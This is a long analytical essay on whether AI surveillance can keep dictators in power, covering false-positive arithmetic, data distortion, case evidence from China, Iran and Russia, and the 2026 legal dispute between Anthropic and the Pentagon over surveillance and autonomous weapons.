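Some political scientists who study dictatorships doubt the assumption behind forecasts of lasting dictatorship, that AI will give a ruler roughly what he wants from it. They expect AI surveillance to make too many mistakes and to hide public anger from the ruler. Others point out that he would come to depend on a new set of people who could turn on him.

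### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a government has software that reads everyone's messages and scores how likely each person is to be organising against it. The government must decide what score is high enough to send the police. If the threshold is low, the police will visit many people who have done nothing and anger their families, but raising it will let more real opponents escape. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They expect governments to swing between the two errors, tightening controls at tense moments and loosening them after a backlash, and they interpret the sudden end of China's pandemic controls as an example.

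The dilemma is severe because real threats are rare. Suppose a city of 1,000,000 people contains 100 threats, and the police use a test that flags 99 per cent of threats and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. The test will flag 99 of the threats, but also 1 per cent of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. Only about 1 per cent of the 10,098 people flagged will be threats.

Raising the threshold only partly helps. Suppose a stricter setting wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand but catches only 70 of the 100 threats. The list shrinks to about 1,070 names, but more than nine in ten are still innocent, and 30 opponents remain free.

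Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, and that better AI will only shift the trade-off. They are right about a single test whose accuracy stays at 99 per cent. But better AI might raise the accuracy, and a government can test people more than once.

### A second check

Suppose the government gives the 10,098 people a second test that is equally accurate and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. It would keep 98 of the 99 threats and about 100 of the 9,999 innocents, so roughly half of the people left on the list would be threats. A third such test would leave 97 threats and one innocent person. Each added test clears innocent people but also misses one more threat, though few rulers would worry about a trade-off that small.

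This works only if the errors are unrelated. Suppose a program flags a novelist who is writing about a revolution because she has asked friends how people smuggle weapons and where the army keeps its tanks. A second program that reads the same messages will probably flag her too. If both programs err on exactly the same people, the second clears none of the innocent people flagged by the first. Even if it clears half of them, about 5,000 remain, and only 2 per cent of the people on the list are threats. A useful second check needs different evidence, such as her bank records or a conversation with her publisher.

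Human investigators can collect that evidence, but Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to become a bottleneck as alerts pile up. Chinese censorship gives some idea of the load. According to ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship*, second-line reviewers, who monitor front-line censors, checked around 50,000 items a day. If one person checked that many in eight hours, each item got about half a second.

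The bottleneck depends on how often the government scans. If an analyst needs an hour for each file, five analysts could review all 10,098 in about a year. The Stasi, with more than 5,000 employees for every million East Germans, could easily have spared five. If a government scanned daily and got 10,098 new names each time, it would need more than 1,200 analysts for the same million people, or over a fifth of a force as large as the Stasi.

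AI could do much of this review cheaply. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that some analysts saw a leaked dataset as a sign that AI was replacing thousands of human censors. But *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) says that people still make the final decision in ambiguous cases, and that it is unclear whether AI has much reduced what China spends on public security.

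The dilemma is harshest when every flag leads to a punishment. If AI makes it easy to investigate everyone who is flagged, a government can also set the first threshold very low, catch nearly all its opponents, and rely on later checks to clear the innocent. But an AI reviewer that only rereads the same messages will repeat many of the first program's mistakes, so governments that can link messages to bank, phone and employment records would gain most.

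A better argument for a limit on accuracy is that people may not know themselves whether they will join a revolt, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet and on who else turns out. Most East Germans said afterwards that their revolution had surprised them. A test of who will rebel may therefore never reach 99 per cent accuracy, but detecting who is already organising doesn't face the same limit, because the evidence exists somewhere. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify a known person, filter predictable content and sort leads for investigators. They doubt that it can pick out unknown future rebels from millions of people, but a ruler who can track known organisers and everyone they meet may not need it to.

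### When the ruler doesn't mind

The prospect of punishing the 9,999 innocent people restrains a ruler only if punishing them harms him. Anastasopoulos and Lian name three such harms: grievances build up, false alarms overwhelm the security services, and citizens learn that obedience doesn't keep them safe.

In the example, though, obedience still keeps people fairly safe. An innocent person has a 1 per cent chance of being flagged and an opponent has a 99 per cent chance, so someone deciding whether to join the opposition has a strong reason to stay out, even though nearly everyone flagged is innocent. Repeated scans could weaken that reason. If the government scanned every month and the errors fell at random each time, about 70 per cent of innocent people would be flagged at least once within ten years.

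If the errors kept affecting the same people, such as members of an unpopular minority, most citizens would remain safe and might not object. The ruler would face less danger, but the injustice to those people would be worse. He could also reduce the anger by using milder penalties, such as refusing to sell suspects train tickets instead of arresting them.

Some rulers have accepted enormous numbers of mistakes. In 1937 and 1938, Stalin's secret police worked to regional quotas and shot close to 700,000 people, a great many of whom had never plotted against him. The terror weakened his state by removing experienced officers shortly before Germany invaded, but he stayed in power until he died in 1953. The calibration dilemma constrains a ruler who needs some public goodwill much more than it constrains one willing to govern by terror.

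Anastasopoulos and Lian also think much of AI's power is a bluff. People censor themselves because a camera might be watching, and when they see the system fail, they become less afraid. In the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, Anastasopoulos says that rulers often gain most when people believe the system sees everything. But people who stop believing this can still have good reason to be careful. Someone who learns that the cameras miss half the faces they should recognise still has an even chance of being recognised, which may keep her at home.

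### People learn the signals

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. If the police look for phones that travel to a protest, protesters leave their phones at home, and software trained on last year's protesters then searches for the wrong patterns. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview by Truex, the political scientist Molly Roberts calls this a game of cat and mouse.

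Law, a former Hong Kong legislator and democracy activist, describes how Chinese internet users invent puns, euphemisms and words that sound like banned ones. He advises people writing on foreign platforms to use plain language instead, so that the government can't collect examples of the coded terms and train its censors on them.

Coded language protects people less as software relies less on words. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) studied an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company. They found that its decisions differed noticeably from those of human censors, but concluded that its main strength was profiling users on a large scale. A pun may disguise what a message means, but the company still knows who sent it, when, and to whom.

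Hiding from the police also makes it harder to reach the public. A code the police can't read will puzzle most strangers too, and a mass movement has to recruit strangers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that information threatens an authoritarian government when it creates shared expectations that make collective action possible, and that control can work without blocking all access to banned information. On that view, a ruler who drives his opponents into small groups that talk in code has achieved much of what he wanted, even if he never learns what they are saying.

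Sometimes a crowd finds a signal that everyone understands at once, as Chinese protesters did in 2022 with blank sheets of paper. Censors will learn to recognise such a signal, perhaps within days, so it won't protect protesters for long. But they may not need long, since Ceaușescu was under arrest within three days of the rally where the crowd turned on him.

### The authoritarian data problem

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that AI could turn dictatorships' wish to concentrate all information in one place from an old weakness into a decisive advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, replied that the information itself is bad. Officials whose careers depend on a number have good reason to falsify it, and software trained on false numbers produces false conclusions that look precise. During China's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved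 people from village homes into city apartments to improve the figures. Democracies also get bad data, but their newspapers and opposition parties can expose it more easily.

Citizens distort the data too, by hiding what they think. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". A program needs examples to learn what a dangerous post looks like, and frightened people don't write them. Yang tested the idea on Chinese censorship data and found that AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises. In a crisis, people suddenly write things that were rare or absent in the program's training data.

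Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes how Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and a Chinese company's model for scoring how politically sensitive a post was. Adding more posts from censored platforms hardly improved accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly. For this reason, Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, warn that data from democracies can be valuable to repressive governments.

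Law thinks foreign data is only a partial remedy, because people inside China write about politics differently, and he cites research in which foreign data failed to make up for the shortage. The two accounts are compatible, since foreign data can help significantly and still leave a gap.

Yang's results may also understate what newer systems can do. A program that learns from posts labelled "sensitive" needs many local examples. A large language model has already been trained on much uncensored political argument from around the world, and its operator can describe what to look for. That ought to make the shortage of local examples less serious. Repeating Yang's experiment with a current model would show by how much.

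Better censorship wouldn't help a ruler find out what people think. If everyone is silent, he may mistake fear for contentment and provoke a revolt he could have avoided. Farrell mentions some ways governments can learn what people think, including petition systems and opinion polls that only officials may read. Governments can also use AI to catch officials who lie. According to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The system apparently worked, but the officials it monitored put pressure on local governments, which began to withdraw it in 2019.

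### Elites, engineers and suppliers

Officials who can replace a ruler are a much greater danger to him than those who can only block a computer system. Insiders removed about two thirds of the fallen dictators in Svolik's records, and AI could create more insiders with the power to do so by making some people very rich or putting them in charge of systems the state can't do without.

In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) draws on his research into dictatorships that opened up their economies. Established elites feared that newly rich outsiders would force their way into power. Where those elites were strong, the dictator often reassured them by cracking down on the opposition, so a threat to elites can make life worse for everyone else.

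Kaire suspects that AI may strengthen China's leader against his own elite. Xi Jinping has put a close ally in charge of the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state has promoted AI firms that follow his priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If the new elite owes its success to him, he can rely on it against the old one. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this will go. It probably depends on whether a ruler can decide who gets rich from AI, which will be easier in China than in a country that imports the technology.

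AI might also reduce a dictator's need to choose subordinates for loyalty over competence. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper, models a dictator whose past repression gives him more to lose from losing power, so he favors loyal subordinates over competent ones and ends up with worse decisions. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* suggests that AI could help by monitoring capable subordinates or replacing them. But for the foreseeable future, such systems will need engineers and data scientists to build and run them.

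Suppose the ruler replaces his six thousand soldiers, police and clerks with machines that sixty engineers maintain. Sixty people are much easier to pay well and watch closely, but each can do far more damage than a disloyal clerk who loses a file, because an engineer might be able to change whose orders the machines follow. The ruler probably can't check the engineers' work himself, so he would need other engineers to check it and would have to trust them instead, much as La Boétie's emperors had to trust their guards.

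Foreign suppliers would also have power over the ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that a handful of firms, most prominently Nvidia, dominate advanced chips, and that very few companies produce the leading models. A ruler who rents AI from a foreign company could lose access overnight. He could avoid this by running an open model on his own computers. But Anastasopoulos and Lian warn democracy activists that such models may contain constraints that are hard to detect, and a dictator should have the same worry.

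Dependence is probably greatest for governments that buy complete systems. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, describe how countries can now buy surveillance technology from China that they could not have built from scratch. They think AI helps these aspiring autocracies more than it helps established ones. A supplier may gain leverage over such a government but has no particular reason to use it on behalf of the citizens. Similarly, if a dictator's own head of AI overthrows him, that person will probably take his place.

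### Opponents have AI too

Roberts expects activists to use AI against governments, as people have done with every new technology since the printing press. With AI, they can quickly produce more material than human censors can easily read. In *China's internet police losing man-versus-machine duel on social media*, Chen reported on a police study that found automated accounts were stretching China's censors to the limit. Chen added that the authorities would probably respond by creating automated accounts of their own.

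A government usually has more money and computers for that contest, as Anastasopoulos and Lian concede. It can also decide which AI its opponents may use. China has banned ChatGPT (Yang 2024, *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*). The political scientist Jennifer Pan says in Truex's interview that the government also requires models on the domestic market to censor their answers. Activists who get access to a foreign model may have to send their plans to a company's servers. Even when both sides can produce unlimited text, they have to compete for people's attention, which Pan considers the real constraint.

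### Cameras and soldiers

Most of these objections are about what a ruler can know. Thresholds, coded language and missing data make it hard to find opponents in a population that looks quiet. These problems would matter much less to a ruler with an army of obedient robots. If he misjudged the public and provoked an uprising that filled the main square with 100,000 people, he could still defeat it without having predicted who was disloyal.

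Bad information could ruin a ruler in other ways, for example by leading him into a war he can't win. Replacing officials with software would remove one source of bad information, since officials distort what they report to protect their careers. But firms would still lie about their profits, and citizens about their opinions.

A ruler's dependence on engineers and suppliers is a much better answer to the claim that AI could replace soldiers and officials, because that dependence grows as machines take over more of the work. Rivalry among elites is also an answer, but only while the ruler still needs human insiders. Opponents with AI might also have an opportunity against robots that they lack against human soldiers. Robots that run the same software share the same flaws, so a single successful attack could disable thousands of them at once.

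Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, much as La Boétie did, that a ruler's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey, no matter how much he can see. This is a strong reply to the view that cameras alone will make a ruler safe, but it doesn't rule out Forethought's scenario, in which machines also make the arrests.

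## What AI surveillance has done for governments so far

Police have used AI to watch people for about a decade, though no police force has machines that make arrests unaided. Such systems might help a government catch particular people, deter protests, or stay in power, but catching people doesn't guarantee the other two. For instance, police may identify everyone at a protest after it has already forced the government to change its policy.

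### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best measurement of deterrence comes from *AI-tocracy* by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They took 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. To estimate how much facial recognition the police had bought in each prefecture, an administrative area one level below a province, they searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from firms that make it.

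When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how much a quantity normally varies), police purchases of facial recognition were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. Purchases of high-resolution cameras rose too. This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, because a prefecture with a lot of it may have bought it in response to frequent unrest.

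The researchers therefore needed a cause of unrest that was unrelated to the police, and they used the weather. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather, but mainly when they already have something to gather about. So the researchers combined 18 daily weather measures with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. One of the most useful was thunder on days with unrest elsewhere, whereas the weather alone predicted little.

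The same favourable conditions produced less unrest where the police had bought more facial recognition. In a prefecture with an average amount, conditions one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised it by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition than average, the rise was 0.69, about a quarter smaller. Cameras alone had no clear effect, but the effect was larger when cameras and facial recognition were combined into one measure, with the rise falling from 0.91 to 0.34.

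The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about half. Extra facial recognition made practically no difference under average conditions, so it seems to have limited surges of unrest without lowering the everyday level.

Prefectures that buy facial recognition might also be richer or better run, and calmer for that reason. To check, the researchers ran a placebo test with AI that other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had bought from the same kind of firm. That AI shouldn't stop protests, and its estimated effect was about a fifth as large as facial recognition's and too small to distinguish from chance. Neither a prefecture's past unrest nor its leaders' promotion prospects explained the result. But police who bought the software may have recruited more informers at the same time, and the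 study could not have detected that.

Another worry is that police who are good at finding protesters may also be good at keeping protests out of the news, so the data could show fewer protests even if just as many took place. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

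The purchases also changed police staffing. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of their recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol duties. This slightly supports the prediction that AI will reduce a ruler's need for helpers, but hiring fewer officers is far from replacing a police force, and someone at a desk still has to read the software's output.

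The firms that won the contracts benefited from them. Beraja and colleagues studied firms whose first police contract came from a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had released about ten more software products (roughly 49 per cent more) than they otherwise would have, and about half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firms also became more likely to export. Police spending on control therefore helped pay for products that the firms could sell to shops and foreign governments.

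The researchers conclude that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other, but they say in a footnote that they don't believe China's political stability "yet" comes primarily from AI. Their data end in 2020 and cover only facial recognition. In 2022, China had its largest protests in decades.

### Red codes and blank paper

During the pandemic, a phone app gave people in China a green, yellow or red health code. A red code could keep its owner off trains, out of public buildings or confined to home. In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their money. When hundreds of them travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand it back, many found that their codes had turned red.

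Zhang reported in the South China Morning Post that Zhengzhou's own disciplinary commission counted 1,317 people with false red codes, only 446 of whom were in the city. The state newspaper Global Times reported in *5 officials in C China's Henan punished* that the other 871 had scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that someone sent them, and their codes turned red wherever they were. Two officials authorised the changes. An official from the office that deals with unrest, another from the health code department and a manager at a local data company carried them out.

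Five people restricted the movements of more than a thousand, using a list of bank customers and a system that everyone already had to use. They didn't need AI to predict who would protest, and they avoided the problem of choosing a threshold because nearly everyone on the list had a grievance against the banks.

It also caused a scandal. The Star's *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) reported that the authorities punished the five in June. A month later, Sixth Tone reported that depositors' codes were still turning red. The red codes had stopped some people from travelling, but on 10 July a large crowd still protested outside a branch of the central bank in Zhengzhou, until men in plain clothes attacked them. The next day, the authorities announced that they would start repaying people with smaller deposits, which was part of what the protesters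 wanted.

The White Paper protests that November were a much harder test. A fire killed ten people in Urumqi, a city under lockdown, and many Chinese suspected that the restrictions had stopped the victims from escaping. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), thousands of people protested in cities including Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu and Wuhan, and some denounced the Communist Party itself. The government had recorded where its citizens went for almost three years, and its police had millions of cameras, but this surveillance did not prevent the protests.

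The police did much better afterwards. They traced protesters through phones and faces and usually made them pledge not to protest again, according to a New York Times report reprinted by the Deccan Herald. Many protesters had no experience of surveillance and couldn't work out how the police had found them. Some deleted foreign apps such as Telegram, which people had used to organise. Wang Shengsheng, a lawyer who advised protesters, told AFP, in a report carried by Mizzima, that police in Beijing might have used phone location data, possibly from health code scans. She inferred this from her clients' accounts, since the police don't publish their methods.

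Some people faced much harsher consequences than a pledge. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China's 'White Paper' Protests* (2025) describes Zeng Yuxuan, who held up a blank sheet of paper and faced a charge of sedition, and Chen Pinlin, who filmed the protests on his phone.

Anastasopoulos and Lian regard both episodes as failures of automated control. That seems right about prevention, but it understates what the police achieved later. No wave of protest on that scale followed, and people who had felt anonymous in a crowd had learned that they weren't. But the government also dropped most of its pandemic restrictions on 7 December, which removed the protesters' main grievance. To tell whether fear or satisfaction kept people from protesting again, researchers would need to survey people the police traced and people they missed, and compare how many in each group joined a later protest about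 something else, but nobody could safely run that survey in China.

### Iran's cameras and machine guns

In 2022, Iranians protested for months after a young woman, Mahsa Amini, died in the custody of the police who enforce the dress code. Security forces killed at least 551 people, according to *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (Sato, 2026), a report to the United Nations. Afterwards, the government installed street cameras that use AI to detect women who have not covered their hair. With cameras like these, the government can penalize many women without an officer confronting each one. But Anastasopoulos and Lian note that women kept defying the rule in public.

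The government could also watch people online. Sato describes a national network that can run without the global internet, phone registration that identifies users, and intelligence agencies that reportedly collected lists of people's social media followers. In June 2025, officials in several cities pressed public employees, including health workers, to install state-linked surveillance apps on their own phones.

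None of this prevented the next uprising. Protests over the economy began on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), and millions of people took part. On the evening of 8 January, the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines, and the killing increased sharply soon afterwards. Witnesses in and around Tehran saw security forces firing on crowds with rifles, shotguns and heavy machine guns.

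The shutdown suggests that surveillance was of limited use to Iran's government in an emergency. A government that could identify the organisers and arrest them quietly would have had good reason to leave the network running, because people reveal where they are and whom they know when they use their phones. Iran's government instead stopped people from communicating, even though it presumably could no longer see much of what they were saying. The near-total shutdown lasted about three weeks, and Sato reports that small businesses that sold online lost up to 80 or 90 per cent of their revenue.

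Nobody knows how many people died. On 21 January the government announced 3,117 deaths, including members of the security forces and 690 people it called rioters. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) had already documented at least 3,428 killings, and the organisation believed the real number was significantly higher. The UK government's *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* cites a human rights news agency that had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was investigating 17,091 more. It also gives estimates ranging from about 12,000 to 20,000. The UN mission, which Iran refused to admit, cited an estimate of more than 7,000 but said it could not yet give a precise figure. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000.

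The confirmed counts are probably too low, because the government cut communications and, according to the mission, threatened families into silence. The highest figure is harder to support. If the news agency had confirmed every death it was investigating, its total would have been about 23,300.

Even on the lowest count, the government put down the protests by having large numbers of armed men shoot people. Surveillance may have helped police find some of the people they arrested, who by one estimate numbered more than 50,000 by mid-February. But the government stayed in power in January because its forces obeyed orders to fire. What happened to it later is even weaker evidence about surveillance, because the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.

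### Moscow's metro and five other systems

Russia offers better evidence that surveillance can stop people before they protest. In 2019, the activist Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police used facial recognition to identify him, and a court fined him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights, but Russia had left the court's jurisdiction the year before, so the ruling did not restrain the Moscow police.

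Moscow's government introduced Sfera, presenting it as a modern way for passengers to pay fares with their faces. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites reports that by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also said that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when they had no protest planned.

For this the police only had to learn when someone they were already looking for entered a station, so they didn't have to guess who might become an opponent. The system probably discouraged other people too, but Russia also introduced long prison sentences for criticising the war in Ukraine, and nobody has separated the effect of the cameras from that of the sentences.

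Sania and colleagues compared Sfera with five other systems. They followed each from the original idea through purchase, testing and launch to its present use, and looked for features that help officials coerce people or escape responsibility.

| System | Where | What it does | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read number plates for police, businesses and residents' associations | Police often gave vague reasons for their searches |
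| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Compare passing faces with those of suspects | Officers had wide discretion over how to use them |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Looked for welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Recommended people as military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a name |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines personal records and camera data for police | It collects information on nearly every part of Uyghurs' lives |
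| Sfera | Moscow | Takes metro fares by face | Police used it against protesters |

Surveillance systems in democracies and autocracies shared several features, though the researchers had expected clear differences. Both kinds of system merge databases that had separate purposes. Xinjiang's platform draws on medical, electricity and second-hand car records, and the American cameras connect to national police databases, some of them out of date. Both also reuse ordinary services for policing, as in Moscow.

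Human checks were often weak as well. The Israeli military said that analysts verified each target that Lavender recommended, but investigative reporting found that they mostly just confirmed that the person was male, although the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. American officers must record why they search for a number plate, but a vague reason gives an auditor little to check. Legal gaps add to the problem. Russia's law on biometric data exempts the police, and Britain has a patchwork of recommendations instead of a law on facial recognition.

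Xinjiang's platform is the most repressive of the police systems, but its decisions were its least sophisticated part. Computer vision helped collect the data, and some cameras tried to recognise Uyghurs by their faces. According to the investigations that Sania and colleagues cite, simple rules then determined whom the police should detain. Those rules flagged a great many harmless people, and the authorities were evidently willing to detain them, so better predictions would have added little to the government's control.

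The comparison doesn't show that democracy makes no difference. The researchers selected six systems that they could classify as tools of surveillance, predictive policing or information control. They looked only for features that help officials abuse power and left those that restrain officials for later work. The same feature can also have very different consequences in different places, since an American driver whom the police stop by mistake can sue, unlike a Uyghur in a detention camp.

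Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that was formally scrapped. The city dropped it after a pilot and several audits for bias, and officials had results showing that it did worse than the process it was meant to replace. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, though this is unconfirmed. The other four are still expanding, including the American and British ones, so elections and a free press have not been enough to stop them.

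### Language models

Most of this evidence is about cameras. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, came into wide use after the period that Beraja and colleagues studied, and research on them since then has mainly covered products and plans. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reported in *The party's AI* (2025) that China was developing models in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, which could help the authorities monitor what people say in those languages. It also described the spread of AI through policing, courts and prisons. In its tests, Chinese models censored their descriptions of politically sensitive pictures as well as their answers to written questions.

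In October 2025, OpenAI said it had banned a user who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system to track the journeys of Uyghurs and others deemed "high-risk". The user was apparently linked to a Chinese government body. The system would have compared people's transport bookings with police records. The request shows that at least one person in or near the government wanted such a system, but not whether anyone built it.

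Language models could be especially useful for catching individuals. Older software could search messages for a banned word, but a person had to read the conversation to tell whether the message was a joke. A language model can summarise thousands of conversations for one officer, including those in languages the officer doesn't speak. That would remove much of the reading that once occupied so many Stasi employees.

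Nobody knows whether it would also reduce protest. Researchers could repeat the weather test with police purchases of language models if the Chinese government still publishes enough of its contracts. They would have to check the news data especially carefully, because software that removes reports of a protest within minutes could make a prefecture look calm when it isn't.

### What would show that AI keeps governments in power

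The weather test counts the protests and other incidents reported in the news. A government can face hundreds of small protests a year without being in danger, yet a single large one can bring it down. Coups are usually the greater danger, and cameras in public squares do little to prevent them.

Comparing how long authoritarian governments last with and without extensive AI surveillance may not reveal its effect, partly because governments rarely fall. Suppose there are 60 such governments, each with a 4 per cent risk of falling in any year, and AI halves that risk to 2 per cent for the 30 that have it. After ten years, about 10 of the governments without AI would have fallen, compared with 5 or 6 of those with it, and that difference could easily be luck. After twenty years, the figures would be about 17 and 10, which could still be luck, and the technology would be very different by then.

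Governments also don't acquire AI at random. A frightened ruler may buy more of it, which would make it look useless, while a rich ruler may buy more and survive because he can pay his soldiers well. Researchers would need something that changed which governments could get the technology without changing how much danger they were in, such as a supplier's decision to stop exporting to a whole region. They could then compare how governments with and without it fared after a common shock, like a jump in world food prices, much as the weather test compared prefectures.

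Researchers would also need better records than now exist. A contract shows that a government bought a system, but not that anyone switched it on or that it watches officers as well as students. Counts of protests should come from sources that the government can't censor, and a list of coups should include failed attempts and, if possible, plots that people abandoned because they feared discovery. Researchers would also want to know whether the security forces obeyed orders during each large uprising. Without that information, they might conclude that surveillance kept a government in power when it survived because its soldiers obeyed.

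The most revealing evidence would be a government's own files, which could show how many plots its software uncovered and how many it missed. Historians know a great deal about the Stasi because East Germans occupied its offices and saved many of its records. But outsiders usually see such files only after a government falls, so they would be least likely to see the files of the governments that AI had protected best.

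## Who can refuse when AI does the work of control

Ceaușescu fell in 1989 after the Romanian army stopped firing on crowds, while Iran's government survived in January 2026 as its security forces kept firing. If machines did the shooting, no soldier could refuse to fire. A refusal would have to come from the company that made the machines, from a court or legislature, or from the AI itself. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department showed some of what companies and courts can do.

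### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon told the company to lift all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and the company agreed to lift most of the remaining restrictions. It kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which can kill without a person making the decision.

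Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control. That objection would no longer apply if the technology improved, which is also when an army of machines would be most useful to a ruler. His objection to surveillance does not depend on reliability, because he argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't deal with.

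On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the exclusions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and on 3 March he designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

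Unlike a soldier who refuses an order, Anthropic did not stop the work by refusing, because the exclusions existed only in its contract. In practice, the Pentagon operated Claude, on systems that Anthropic could not see into, alter or shut down, so the Pentagon might have broken the terms without Anthropic finding out. The Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

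### Who decides what is lawful

Hegseth accused "unelected tech executives" of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic. If suppliers may forbid lawful uses they dislike, one of them could delay a war Congress has approved, or refuse to help with tax investigations that might embarrass its shareholders.

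Requiring a company's permission for exceptions could also be dangerous, because an officer under attack may not have time to call. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them for permission to go beyond the exclusions. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

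The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

The value of Parnell's assurance depends on what counts as mass surveillance. American agencies have bought people's location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Suppose an analyst needs a day to work out from such records where one person sleeps, worships and meets friends. Doing this for a million people would take 4,000 analysts a full year, so few governments would try it. The cost of that labour used to protect people where the law did not, but an AI system could do the work cheaply without any change in the law.

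It also depends on who interprets the law. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, under secret court orders. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents that revealed this to the public, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised it. A supplier that agreed to "all lawful uses" in 2006 would have had to accept the government's interpretation of the law for nine years.

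The Pentagon is right that a company shouldn't decide how closely a government may watch its citizens. But voters don't decide it either if the law is out of date and officials interpret it in secret. Anthropic also had no veto in the ordinary sense, since the Pentagon could buy from another company and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, backed Anthropic in court. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Guariglia (2026) writes for the group that the government shouldn't penalise companies for refusing to conduct mass surveillance. EFF also argues that people's privacy shouldn't depend on what companies choose to do. Legislation would protect it better, but laws often exempt the agencies that are best at watching people. The campaign group Privacy International has criticised such exemptions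 for Britain's intelligence agencies. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, those agencies can set aside most of the law's principles when national security requires it, and a minister's signed certificate is conclusive evidence that it does.

### Two rulings on the same refusal

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and on 27 August Lin struck down one of them, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance and praised its work while the exclusions were in force, and officials first suggested that it was a supply chain risk after the disagreement became public. The day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile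 with a fear of sabotage. The relevant law also covers only sabotage by an "adversary".

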